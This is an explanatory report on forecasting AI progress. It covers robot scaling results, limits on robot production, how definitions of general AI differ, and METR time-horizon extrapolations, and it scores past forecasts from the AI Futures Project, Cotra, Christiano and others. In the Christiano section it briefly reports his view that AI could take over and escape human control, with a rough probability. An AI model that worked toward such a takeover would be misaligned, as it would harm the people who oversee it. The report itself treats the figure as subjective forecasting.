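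Success at actual tasks rose with computing power too, but some abilities appeared only above a certain size. In simulation, only models with at least 2 billion parameters could solve object-handling problems that required planning several moves ahead. Smaller models also often opened the gripper by accident and dropped what they were carrying. Prediction error fell smoothly over the same range, so forecasters could use it as an early sign of progress, much as they can use partial credit for language models.

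The tests on real robots covered grasping, lifting and placing objects, which are much simpler than most chores. The formula relates performance to computing power rather than to dates, so forecasting with it requires predicting how fast computing power for robots will grow and whether developers can collect enough training data to use that power.

### Steps or steady gains?

Both studies found steady gains from scale, but only with a suitable method. Longer training sequences helped RoboTTT but not GDN. RoboJEPA scaled predictably with an image-processing network called V-JEPA 2.1, but not with the earlier V-JEPA 2. Reasoning models similarly jumped when the method behind them was introduced, then improved steadily. RT-2 and the models built on it may fit the same pattern, though the evidence for the early jump is mostly impressive examples.

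Google's latest robot models, Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5, came out 103 days apart, and success on some tasks may have doubled in that time. To call this a jump, a forecaster would need to know how fast success on those tasks had been rising before, because two results are compatible with a straight line, an exponential curve or a sudden step.

The reported task lengths can't replace that missing trend. METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, but when Google describes tasks "lasting several minutes", it means how long the robot takes. If horizons were measured in robot time, a slower robot doing the same job would appear to have a longer one.

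Forecasters could extrapolate a trend if independent testers ran every new model on the same set of household and factory tasks. Meta has released all of RoboJEPA's trained models and code, so other laboratories can check its scaling law. Google has opened its July planning model to outside developers but shares its action models only with partners, so outsiders can test its robots' planning much more easily than their movements.

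## Where do robots fit in forecasts of AI progress?

Some forecasts define general AI as including the ability to control a robot, and others leave out physical work, so two forecasters can agree about the technology and still give very different dates. Trends in language models are a reasonable guide to how well robots will plan, but a poor guide to how reliably robots will handle objects. These trends don't help predict how many robots factories can build.

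### The model car in the definition

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one, about "weakly general AI", was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and its criteria involve only conversation, exams and a video game. The harder one also requires a robot. According to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the harder question on the forecasting site Manifold, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from human-readable instructions.

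The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that covers only mainly non-physical occupations and so does not require robots.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | The institute's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | None | Assemble the model car once | None |
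| Conversation | A Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges who ask difficult questions | No separate test |
| Knowledge and skill | 90% on a test of what pronouns refer to, and a maths score in the top quarter of American school-leavers taking the SAT | 90% on average on MMLU, and 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first try | Better than the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation |
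| Other conditions | Learn an Atari game in under 100 hours of play | One system must do everything | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

In late October 2025, the easier question, now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), had a median date of October 2027, while the harder question's median was June 2033. The gap of more than five years can't all be due to the model car, because the harder question also has a tougher Turing test and a programming test. The knowledge test probably adds little, since models had already reached the 90% average by 2025 and the condition has become easier. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average, but a March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the average. Metaculus would have to ask the same forecasters the same question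 without the car to isolate the effect of the robot.

Removing robots from a definition of AGI does not necessarily lead to earlier forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top professionals in every office job, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Forecasters apparently consider this much harder than passing a few tests and building one model car, though the two forecasts also came from different groups.

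A single demonstration is enough to meet the robot condition, so a very unreliable robot could pass. Suppose the kit takes 200 steps, and a robot that cannot repair its mistakes gets each step right 98% of the time. It would complete the car in about 1.8% of attempts, but a company that filmed fifty attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success. The criteria also don't forbid training on this particular kit.

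Even so, robots were some way from this in early 2026. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put assembling IKEA furniture at an early research stage. In the closest demonstration they found, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

Forecasters can avoid these complications by asking about robots alone. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a general-purpose robot that learns new tasks and costs around $20,000 by 2030 at 74%. Rivière and Denain already list one humanoid, 1X's Neo, at $20,000, so the main uncertainty is whether such a machine can learn new tasks.

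### Can a robot have a time horizon?

A time horizon is an example of what Nguyen and Fithian call capability anchoring, which expresses an AI system's ability on an outside scale. Researchers could use a measurement other than the time humans take on a task, but it would have to predict which tasks AI systems fail.

The exponential trends that METR found in other domains in July 2025 rose at different rates. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about every 20 months, more slowly than the horizon for software. The time a task takes humans predicts well whether AI will succeed at METR's software tasks. For questions about videos, human time correlated only weakly with success, and METR doubted that a time horizon was a sound measure there. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, in which human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of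 economically relevant tasks.

Driving at least suits the idea of a horizon, because it is one continuous activity. Suppose a car needs human help once every ten hours on average, and is equally likely to need it in any minute. By Ord's half-life formula, it has a 50% chance of driving for 6.9 hours without help, and its 99% horizon is six minutes.

The time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of its difficulty for robots when the task involves handling objects. By that measure, walking 500 metres to deliver a meal, which takes about six minutes, is far harder than unlocking a door, which takes a few seconds. Robots already make such deliveries to paying customers, but Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to unlock a door, and it succeeded 52% of the time on average across a set of tasks that included using a key.

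Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Similarly, Google's humanoid was far better at unscrewing a light bulb than at screwing one in, though both take a person about the same time.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that human time may not be the best measure for robotics, but they did not analyse robot data or propose a replacement. Two possible measures are the precision a task requires and how often the robot must make and break contact with an object. Like human time, either would need to be checked across many tasks and several robots before anyone could use it to plot a trend.

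### What to measure instead

Until a better scale exists, forecasters can track several simpler measures. For household robots, the most important is success in unfamiliar places. Rivière and Denain consider the ability to cope with new objects, settings and tasks the main bottleneck, and most demonstrations they reviewed used robots trained for a particular task in a particular setting. Testers should vary the state of the objects as well as the home, because a robot may work in a kitchen it has never seen and still fail when the dishwasher is nearly full or food has dried onto the plates.

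The time between human interventions shows how much supervision a robot needs, but it can leave out mistakes that nobody steps in to fix. DYNA Robotics reports that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without any intervention, at a 99.4% success rate, which implies about five bad folds. Forecasters therefore need to measure the quality of the finished work separately.

Robots can offset slower work with longer hours. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. But a robot that runs 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works 140 hours a week, compared with 40 for a full-time employee, so it can be three and a half times slower and still match the employee's weekly output. In a home, a robot five times slower than its owner may be just as useful if it works while the owner is out.

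### Why robots could lag

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He argued that our ancestors evolved perception and movement, which now feel effortless, over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. The observation, known as Moravec's paradox, still describes much of robotics. Rivière and Denain rated 14 tasks in February 2026, before Google released its latest models.

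| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages, folding basic laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a large building, delivering food |
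| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse, inspecting things underwater |

Moravec counted mobility among the hard skills, yet moving around is now what robots do best, so his paradox is a pattern with exceptions. It also can't be used to predict how long the lag will last, which depends partly on its cause. If handling objects is hard mainly because nobody has collected enough examples, companies can shorten the lag by paying to collect more. If contact between objects is inherently harder to predict than text, they will also need better methods.

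Robots have far fewer examples to learn from than language models do. *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that language models could learn from text that people had already written for other purposes. Robot data doesn't exist until someone runs a robot or a simulator. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, while RT-2 had recordings of about 130,000 robot tasks. If each task took 50 cycles and each cycle gave the robot eight numbers to imitate, the recordings contained about 52 million numbers, and GPT-3 had nearly 6,000 times as many tokens. This comparison is crude because each set of eight numbers also came with an image.

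Physical conditions also multiply, so a robot that faces ten objects, ten camera positions, ten levels of clutter and ten materials could encounter 10,000 combinations. Practising each condition separately would cover only 40 cases. Recordings from one robot may not be useful for training another. Google DeepMind (2026) describes moving skills between robot bodies as "incredibly difficult", although its models now need little extra data to adapt to some new bodies.

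Trial and error is harder in the physical world. A developer can run thousands of copies of a coding agent at once and delete their mistakes. Ten thousand attempts at a two-minute chore would occupy one robot for two weeks without a break, and someone would have to reset the room after each attempt. Nie and colleagues add that exploring without guidance can lead a real robot to take unsafe actions.

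The reliability a robot needs depends on the job. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. The two researchers think consumers would accept a robot that does laundry and cleaning with just over 90% reliability. At ten chores a day, 90% means about one daily failure, which an owner might tolerate if it is only a badly folded shirt. Mistakes are harder to fix in cooking, because food can burn while the robot retries a step. Coding agents can recover from many more of their mistakes.

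Hardware would slow the spread of robots even if their software suddenly became good enough. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and buyers mostly wanted them for research or marketing.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid in the analysis needs four reducers of one particular type, and the world makes about 2 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry buys any. Designs with more dexterous hands could need three times as many. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

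Denain and Rivière imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. At a constant 10 million a year, producing a billion robots would take a century. Their estimates assume that people run the expansion, which could go faster if robots helped build factories and other robots.

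Customers may also be slow to adopt the machines. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that all computer science graduate students knew of the Linux operating system within five years of its start in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. He expects hardware to take even longer. All of this matters a great deal for forecasts about jobs, but it doesn't affect a forecast that requires only one demonstration, such as the one about the model car.

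### Why robots could catch up quickly

Developers can give a robot a better planner as soon as a better language model comes out. Nie and colleagues connected GPT-6 Astra to a robot's tools without retraining any model. People first show the robot a few successful examples of a task. Astra identifies the subgoals the examples share and stores each as a reusable skill, with a check for whether the skill worked. During a new task, Astra chooses skills one at a time, while separate software controls movement and contact.

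Astra succeeded 99.9% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated handling tasks, and 92.4% of the time on a version with altered conditions. It also completed some tasks without any examples, but too unreliably for the researchers to keep those behaviours as skills. Astra saves skills and notes about past failures, so it can learn on the job in a limited way. Nie and colleagues predict that errors on new tasks will fall smoothly as this store of experience grows, but this still needs testing over long periods.

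Robots can't benefit from every improvement in reasoning, because some improvements come from thinking for longer. A coding agent can spend twenty minutes on a problem. Long chains of thought can also help a robot plan its afternoon, but they are too slow when it has to stop a tray from slipping. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* puts the response time required for safe operation at under a second, and describes a planner that runs at four times the speed of much larger models.

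Simulation could ease the shortage of data. A simulated kitchen is largely code, which frontier models write well, so they could create far more practice rooms than people could build by hand. SkildAI, a robotics company, already trains its models in huge simulations with many kinds of robot body. However, Rivière and Denain report that skills learned in simulation carry over to reality less dependably for handling objects than for navigation. Handling objects is also where robots most need to improve. If the simulated plates have the wrong friction, a robot can practise extensively and still drop real ones.

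### Is robotics where language models were in 2020?

Dates offer one way to test Lee's comparison of RT-2 with GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and turned it into ChatGPT two years later. By Lee's account, the industry reached capable coding agents such as Claude Code in 2025. He doesn't give a timetable for robots, but the same intervals starting from RT-2 in July 2023 would put the robot equivalent of ChatGPT in 2025 and that of Claude Code in 2028.

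The 2025 date passed without a robot that ordinary people could use for nearly as many purposes as ChatGPT. Unlike GPT-3, the best robot models in early 2026 still needed special training for difficult tasks. Google DeepMind's shoelace-tying robot learned from 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of the task and 3,000 of a messier one. It succeeded 70% of the time on the easy version and 40% on the messier one.

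Rivière and Denain compare robotics to an earlier stage in the history of language models. In the 2010s, adapting a model trained on a broad range of text became better than training a new model for each task. Robotics seems to be reaching the same point. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, the Toyota Research Institute's broadly trained model matched or beat specialist models on nearly all tasks. By this comparison, robotics in early 2026 had not yet reached its GPT-3 stage.

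The source of the improvement also differs. GPT-3 learned to predict text from a larger supply of text. RT-2 could recognise things it had learned about from the internet, but it learned its movements from robot recordings. Better language models can keep adding to a robot's general knowledge without teaching it how to handle a wet plate.

Lee's comparison is stronger on the benefits of scale. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports that the company Generalist found its robot models improved with more data and computing power, and claims production-level success rates on a broad range of skills. These are a company's claims about its own product, but RoboTTT and RoboJEPA also improved steadily with scale. Robot developers may therefore be able to make progress by spending more on scale, as language-model developers did,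 though they will have to pay for most of the data first. The comparison is a good reason to expect continued improvement, but it doesn't help much in predicting when robots will reach a given level.

### What a robot forecast can borrow

A forecaster can separate the parts of a robot's work and use different evidence for each.

| Part of the forecast | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Understanding requests and recognising objects | Trends in models that handle language and images |
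| Planning a job and changing the plan | Trends in language models, allowing for the robot's need to respond quickly |
| Gripping, inserting and pouring | Repeated independent tests on the same physical tasks |
| Working in new homes | Success rates in places absent from the training data |
| Number of robots in use | Factory capacity, supply of parts and price |

A robot's overall progress is limited by the part of it that improves most slowly. Suppose a household robot chooses a correct plan 80% of the time and carries out a correct plan 60% of the time, so it finishes 48% of its chores. If a new language model raises the planning rate to 99%, the robot finishes 59% of them. Even a perfect planner would bring the share of finished chores only to 60%, and further gains would have to come from better movement or from recovering after a mistake.

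## What have forecasters predicted, and how well have they done?

Most AI forecasts that can be checked so far underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests. The clearest overestimate was about real work. Forecasters expected AI to speed up programmers in 2025 much more than it did. The predicted dates for AI to take over AI research or surpass people at everything have not yet arrived.

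### Three methods

Forecasters can extend a trend, model the causes of progress or pool people's judgments. To extend a trend, they estimate how fast a measured quantity is growing and assume that the rate will last. This method requires few assumptions, but it doesn't show in advance when the causes of the growth will change.

Forecasters can model the causes of progress with equations, as Whitfill and colleagues did with computing power. They can use such a model to study questions they can't study with a trend line, such as what happens when AI does more of the research. But the equations depend on some numbers that nobody has measured well.

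Pooling judgments means asking many people and usually taking the median answer. People can weigh evidence that can't be put into an equation, but they often read the same reports, so even a large group can make the same mistake.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on trends and a causal model, then adjusts the results by judgment. It first built its model around the "automated coder", an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power and algorithmic progress an automated coder would require. But nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does.

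So in August they switched to uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the engineers at these companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the amount above 1. If that amount starts at 0.5 and keeps doubling, uplift goes from 1.5 to 2, 3 and then 5. This measure is closer to the question, but it relies partly on engineers' estimates of their own speed, which may be too high.

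### From two days' work to a month's

Suppose the best models reached a 16-hour horizon in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. A forecaster wants to know when they will reach 167 hours, a working month. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

The date then depends on the doubling time. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it, calculated a doubling time of 129 days from METR's results since 2023. The table compares this with METR's latest and original figures.

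| Doubling time | Time needed | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 12 months | May 2027 |
| 129 days | 14 months | July 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 months | April 2028 |

An error in the starting point matters less than the choice of rate. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, every date moves earlier by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the fastest rate and seven at the slowest. The choice between those two rates moves the date by almost a year, and the difference grows for longer horizons. The horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in June 2028 at the fastest rate and in mid-2030 at the slowest.

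Horizons might also start to grow faster near this length. Ajeya Cotra's post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (also published in Planned Obsolescence as *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, 2026) points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging but can divide up a month-long project. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might act as managers and split much larger projects among the rest. Horizons would then grow faster than the trend without a matching improvement in individual agents.

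Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague of hers suggests measuring how long a large team, rather than one person, would take. The two times are nearly equal for the tasks METR has used so far, but they could soon diverge.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

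In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which the group infers that the company is progressing 1.7 times as fast because of AI.

The group's methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

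| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the ability to choose promising ideas | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Assume a self-sustaining loop, in a simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027 |
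| Run the causal model, keeping only futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of the methods behind these dates draw on METR's study or on Anthropic's own figures, so the dates are not independent confirmation. If METR is wrong about how much AI contributes, several of the dates are wrong too.

The February date deserves the least trust. Lifland and colleagues ran their model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large. The date therefore depends on a small, improbable share of the simulations from a model that had just failed an important test. The group looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because the acceleration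 then looked less steep.

The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress were only 1.3 times as fast as before. In that case, METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the increase would mean that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.24.

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

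### Christiano and a sceptic

Paul Christiano argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (16 November 2026), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He describes this as AI much better than people at almost everything, and says people would have little chance of controlling it. He puts the risk that AI takes over within a year closer to 10% than to 1%.

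He reasons partly by analogy with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine-learning research sped up similarly. He concedes that machine-learning research is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but it also attracts more investment. The analogy is weakest on checking results, because nobody can quickly check a research direction the way a program can check a proof.

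In his November lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano says that any figure for the risk of a takeover, including his own, is a subjective opinion. There is, he says, no quantitative model or set of similar past events from which to calculate it.

His new forecast is hard to reconcile with his earlier prediction that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. If superintelligence came in 2027 and transformed the economy soon afterwards, there would be no time for the four-year doubling to come first. Both forecasts could still come true if the economy took years to respond.

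Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is much more doubtful about a fast feedback loop. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), from 27 November, he gives a 10–20% chance that within three years AI will speed up research enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months, on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. He thinks the evidence is too thin to support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo, in the same conversation, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

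Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed all three, has moved towards the faster view. He had long argued that models' poor ability to learn on the job held them back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Different questions, different decades

Pooled forecasts give much later dates, but they also answer different questions.

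| Who answered | Question | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | When will one system pass a set of conversation, exam and video-game tests? | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | When will one system pass harder tests and also assemble a model car? | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | When will AI beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation? | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
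| AI researchers, 2023 | When will machines outperform people at every task? | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | When will all human labour be automated? | 2116 |

Neither the first row nor the third should be read as support, for Christiano and Erdil respectively. A system could meet the criteria of the first Metaculus question and still be a mediocre accountant. The institute's date assumes that such AI will arrive this century, so the overall chance its experts give to its arrival by 2050 is below 50%.

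The last two rows come from one survey, which Sarma and colleagues describe in their RAND report. The medians are 69 years apart because full automation requires someone to build the machines and companies to deploy them. Rewording a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The survey is old, since the researchers answered it before the first reasoning models existed.

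Definitions do not explain every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work at the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions. Kokotajlo and Erdil discussed the same feedback loop over roughly the same years, but their probabilities differ by a factor of at least 2.5.

### Forecasts that were too slow

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40 hours. The older growth rate implied a little under 20 hours, and she added some time in case growth had sped up.

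Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. Cotra concluded that her forecast was already much too low and raised it to more than 100 hours. METR's older tests can't measure horizons that long, so they can't be used to score her forecast precisely. But if the best models had 16-hour horizons in May, they should reach about 34 hours by the end of December even if horizons double only every seven months, and about 70 hours if they double every 3.6 months. Her original median would be too low in either case, and her new guess may be too high.

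Her mistake was the rate she chose. If she had started from Opus 4.5's five hours and assumed doubling every 3.6 months, she would have predicted a little over 60 hours for the end of 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expected modest growth. Its median forecast for the best 80% horizon was 3.4 hours, and the best measured value had reached 3.1 hours by May 2026. The gap is about an eighth of a doubling, or two to four weeks of progress, so the forecast was too low for any date after about June unless growth stopped.

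Some forecasters also underestimated how much time horizons vary with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says its author had expected horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times longer than on METR's tasks, but now puts the ratio at about 20 and considers more than 100 plausible. At 3.6 months per doubling, a fivefold error equals about eight months of progress. The same author thinks horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

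Many specialists also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research, if METR is right about Anthropic.

### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI agents improving gradually through 2025 and 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents would then speed up AI research enough for AI to pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The scenario's timeline was faster than its authors' median forecasts at the time.

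In February 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. If the rest of the scenario unfolded at that pace, AI would pass human level in autumn 2028 instead of mid-2027.

The results behind that average varied widely. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, points out that uplift had reached only 17% of the prediction, while AI companies' revenue had reached 80%. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction also raised the average. Uplift matters most in a scenario about AI speeding up AI research, so 65% was a generous score for the central prediction. A member of the group replied that revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction.

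The authors started with too high an estimate of uplift, meaning how much AI was already helping. Malo and colleagues describe a randomized trial, published after the scenario, which found that AI tools of early 2025 slowed experienced programmers working on familiar code. In a comment on the grading, one of the scenario's authors wrote that uplift in late 2025 was about what the group had believed it to be early that year (AI Futures Project (2026)). On that account, the scenario's starting estimate was most of a year ahead of reality, although uplift did grow during the year.

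By November 2026 the group had reversed its verdict on speed. It calculates that AI's contribution to Anthropic's progress is five months ahead of the scenario. This figure is based on one company's overall rate of progress, whereas the earlier grade averaged many predictions, so it does not mean that everything in *AI 2027* is five months early.

Metaculus forecasters may also have been too optimistic. Between October 2025 and July 2026, their median date for weakly general AI moved from October 2027 to August 2028, so it stayed about two years away. This revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecast was wrong, and one possible reason for it is that somebody has to organise the tests before the question can resolve. During the same months, the date for the harder question, which involves a model car, moved eight months earlier. Both shifts are small compared with the longer-term change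 reported by Sarma and colleagues, in which forecasts of this kind went from about 50 years away to about five.

### When forecasters keep changing their minds

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group moved its dates slightly earlier and said that better evidence had made it somewhat more confident. METR's study then contradicted the group's December assumption about how much AI would speed up research.

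Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is reasonable, but well-calibrated forecasters should not be able to guess the direction of their next change, because any change they expect should already be in the forecast. The group's last three revisions all moved dates earlier. If earlier and later were equally likely each time, all three would go in the same direction one time in four, so this is only weak evidence that the group was adjusting too slowly.

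The survey of AI researchers showed a similar shift. Between 2022 and 2023, their median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts from expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved in the same direction, which makes the shift more credible, though the three methods share important weaknesses.

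### Do the results favour trends or breaks?

Extending the recent trend has predicted test results about a year ahead better than the alternatives here. Cotra would have been closer if she had relied more on that trend. Ge and colleagues expected growth in time horizons to level off, but newer models soon passed the ceiling their simple curve implied. The forecasters who did worst on time horizons mostly trusted an older, slower rate or expected a slowdown.

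Trend extension also had a serious failure. Someone who extended the Epoch index in mid-2024 would have missed both the jump with o1 and the steeper slope after it. People who expected breaks were right that progress could change abruptly, but few had named a date or a size, so they deserve little credit for predicting this break.

*AI 2027* combined the two views by predicting gradual gains first and a feedback loop later. The first dates it gave for uplift were too early, but METR's evidence now supports its claim that AI would speed up AI research. That evidence does not yet show the self-sustaining explosion that the scenario predicted for 2027.

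These forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because many concern METR's measurements or the same few models. One surprising release can prove a dozen forecasters wrong at once. Forecasters who publish their mistakes may also differ from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to tell whose probabilities to trust.

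Even a resolved forecast may be only weak evidence of the forecaster's judgment. Suppose Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and a sceptic gives 3%. If the year passes without it, someone who began with equal confidence in both should favour the sceptic by only about three to two, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 97% chance and Christiano gave it 67%. If superintelligence does arrive, the same person should favour Christiano by about eleven to one.

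The most dramatic forecasts, from Christiano and the AI Futures Project, assume that companies continue developing AI without deliberately slowing down, so a deliberate slowdown would leave those forecasts untested. Both also urge companies to slow down, and their forecasts could help persuade companies to do so.

Some forecasts will be easier to check. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this as a testable claim, calls it unlikely to come true, and calls it unfortunate that the company made no intermediate predictions. Erdil expects that by next year there will be AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and AI that can control a robot folding laundry at roughly human speed.
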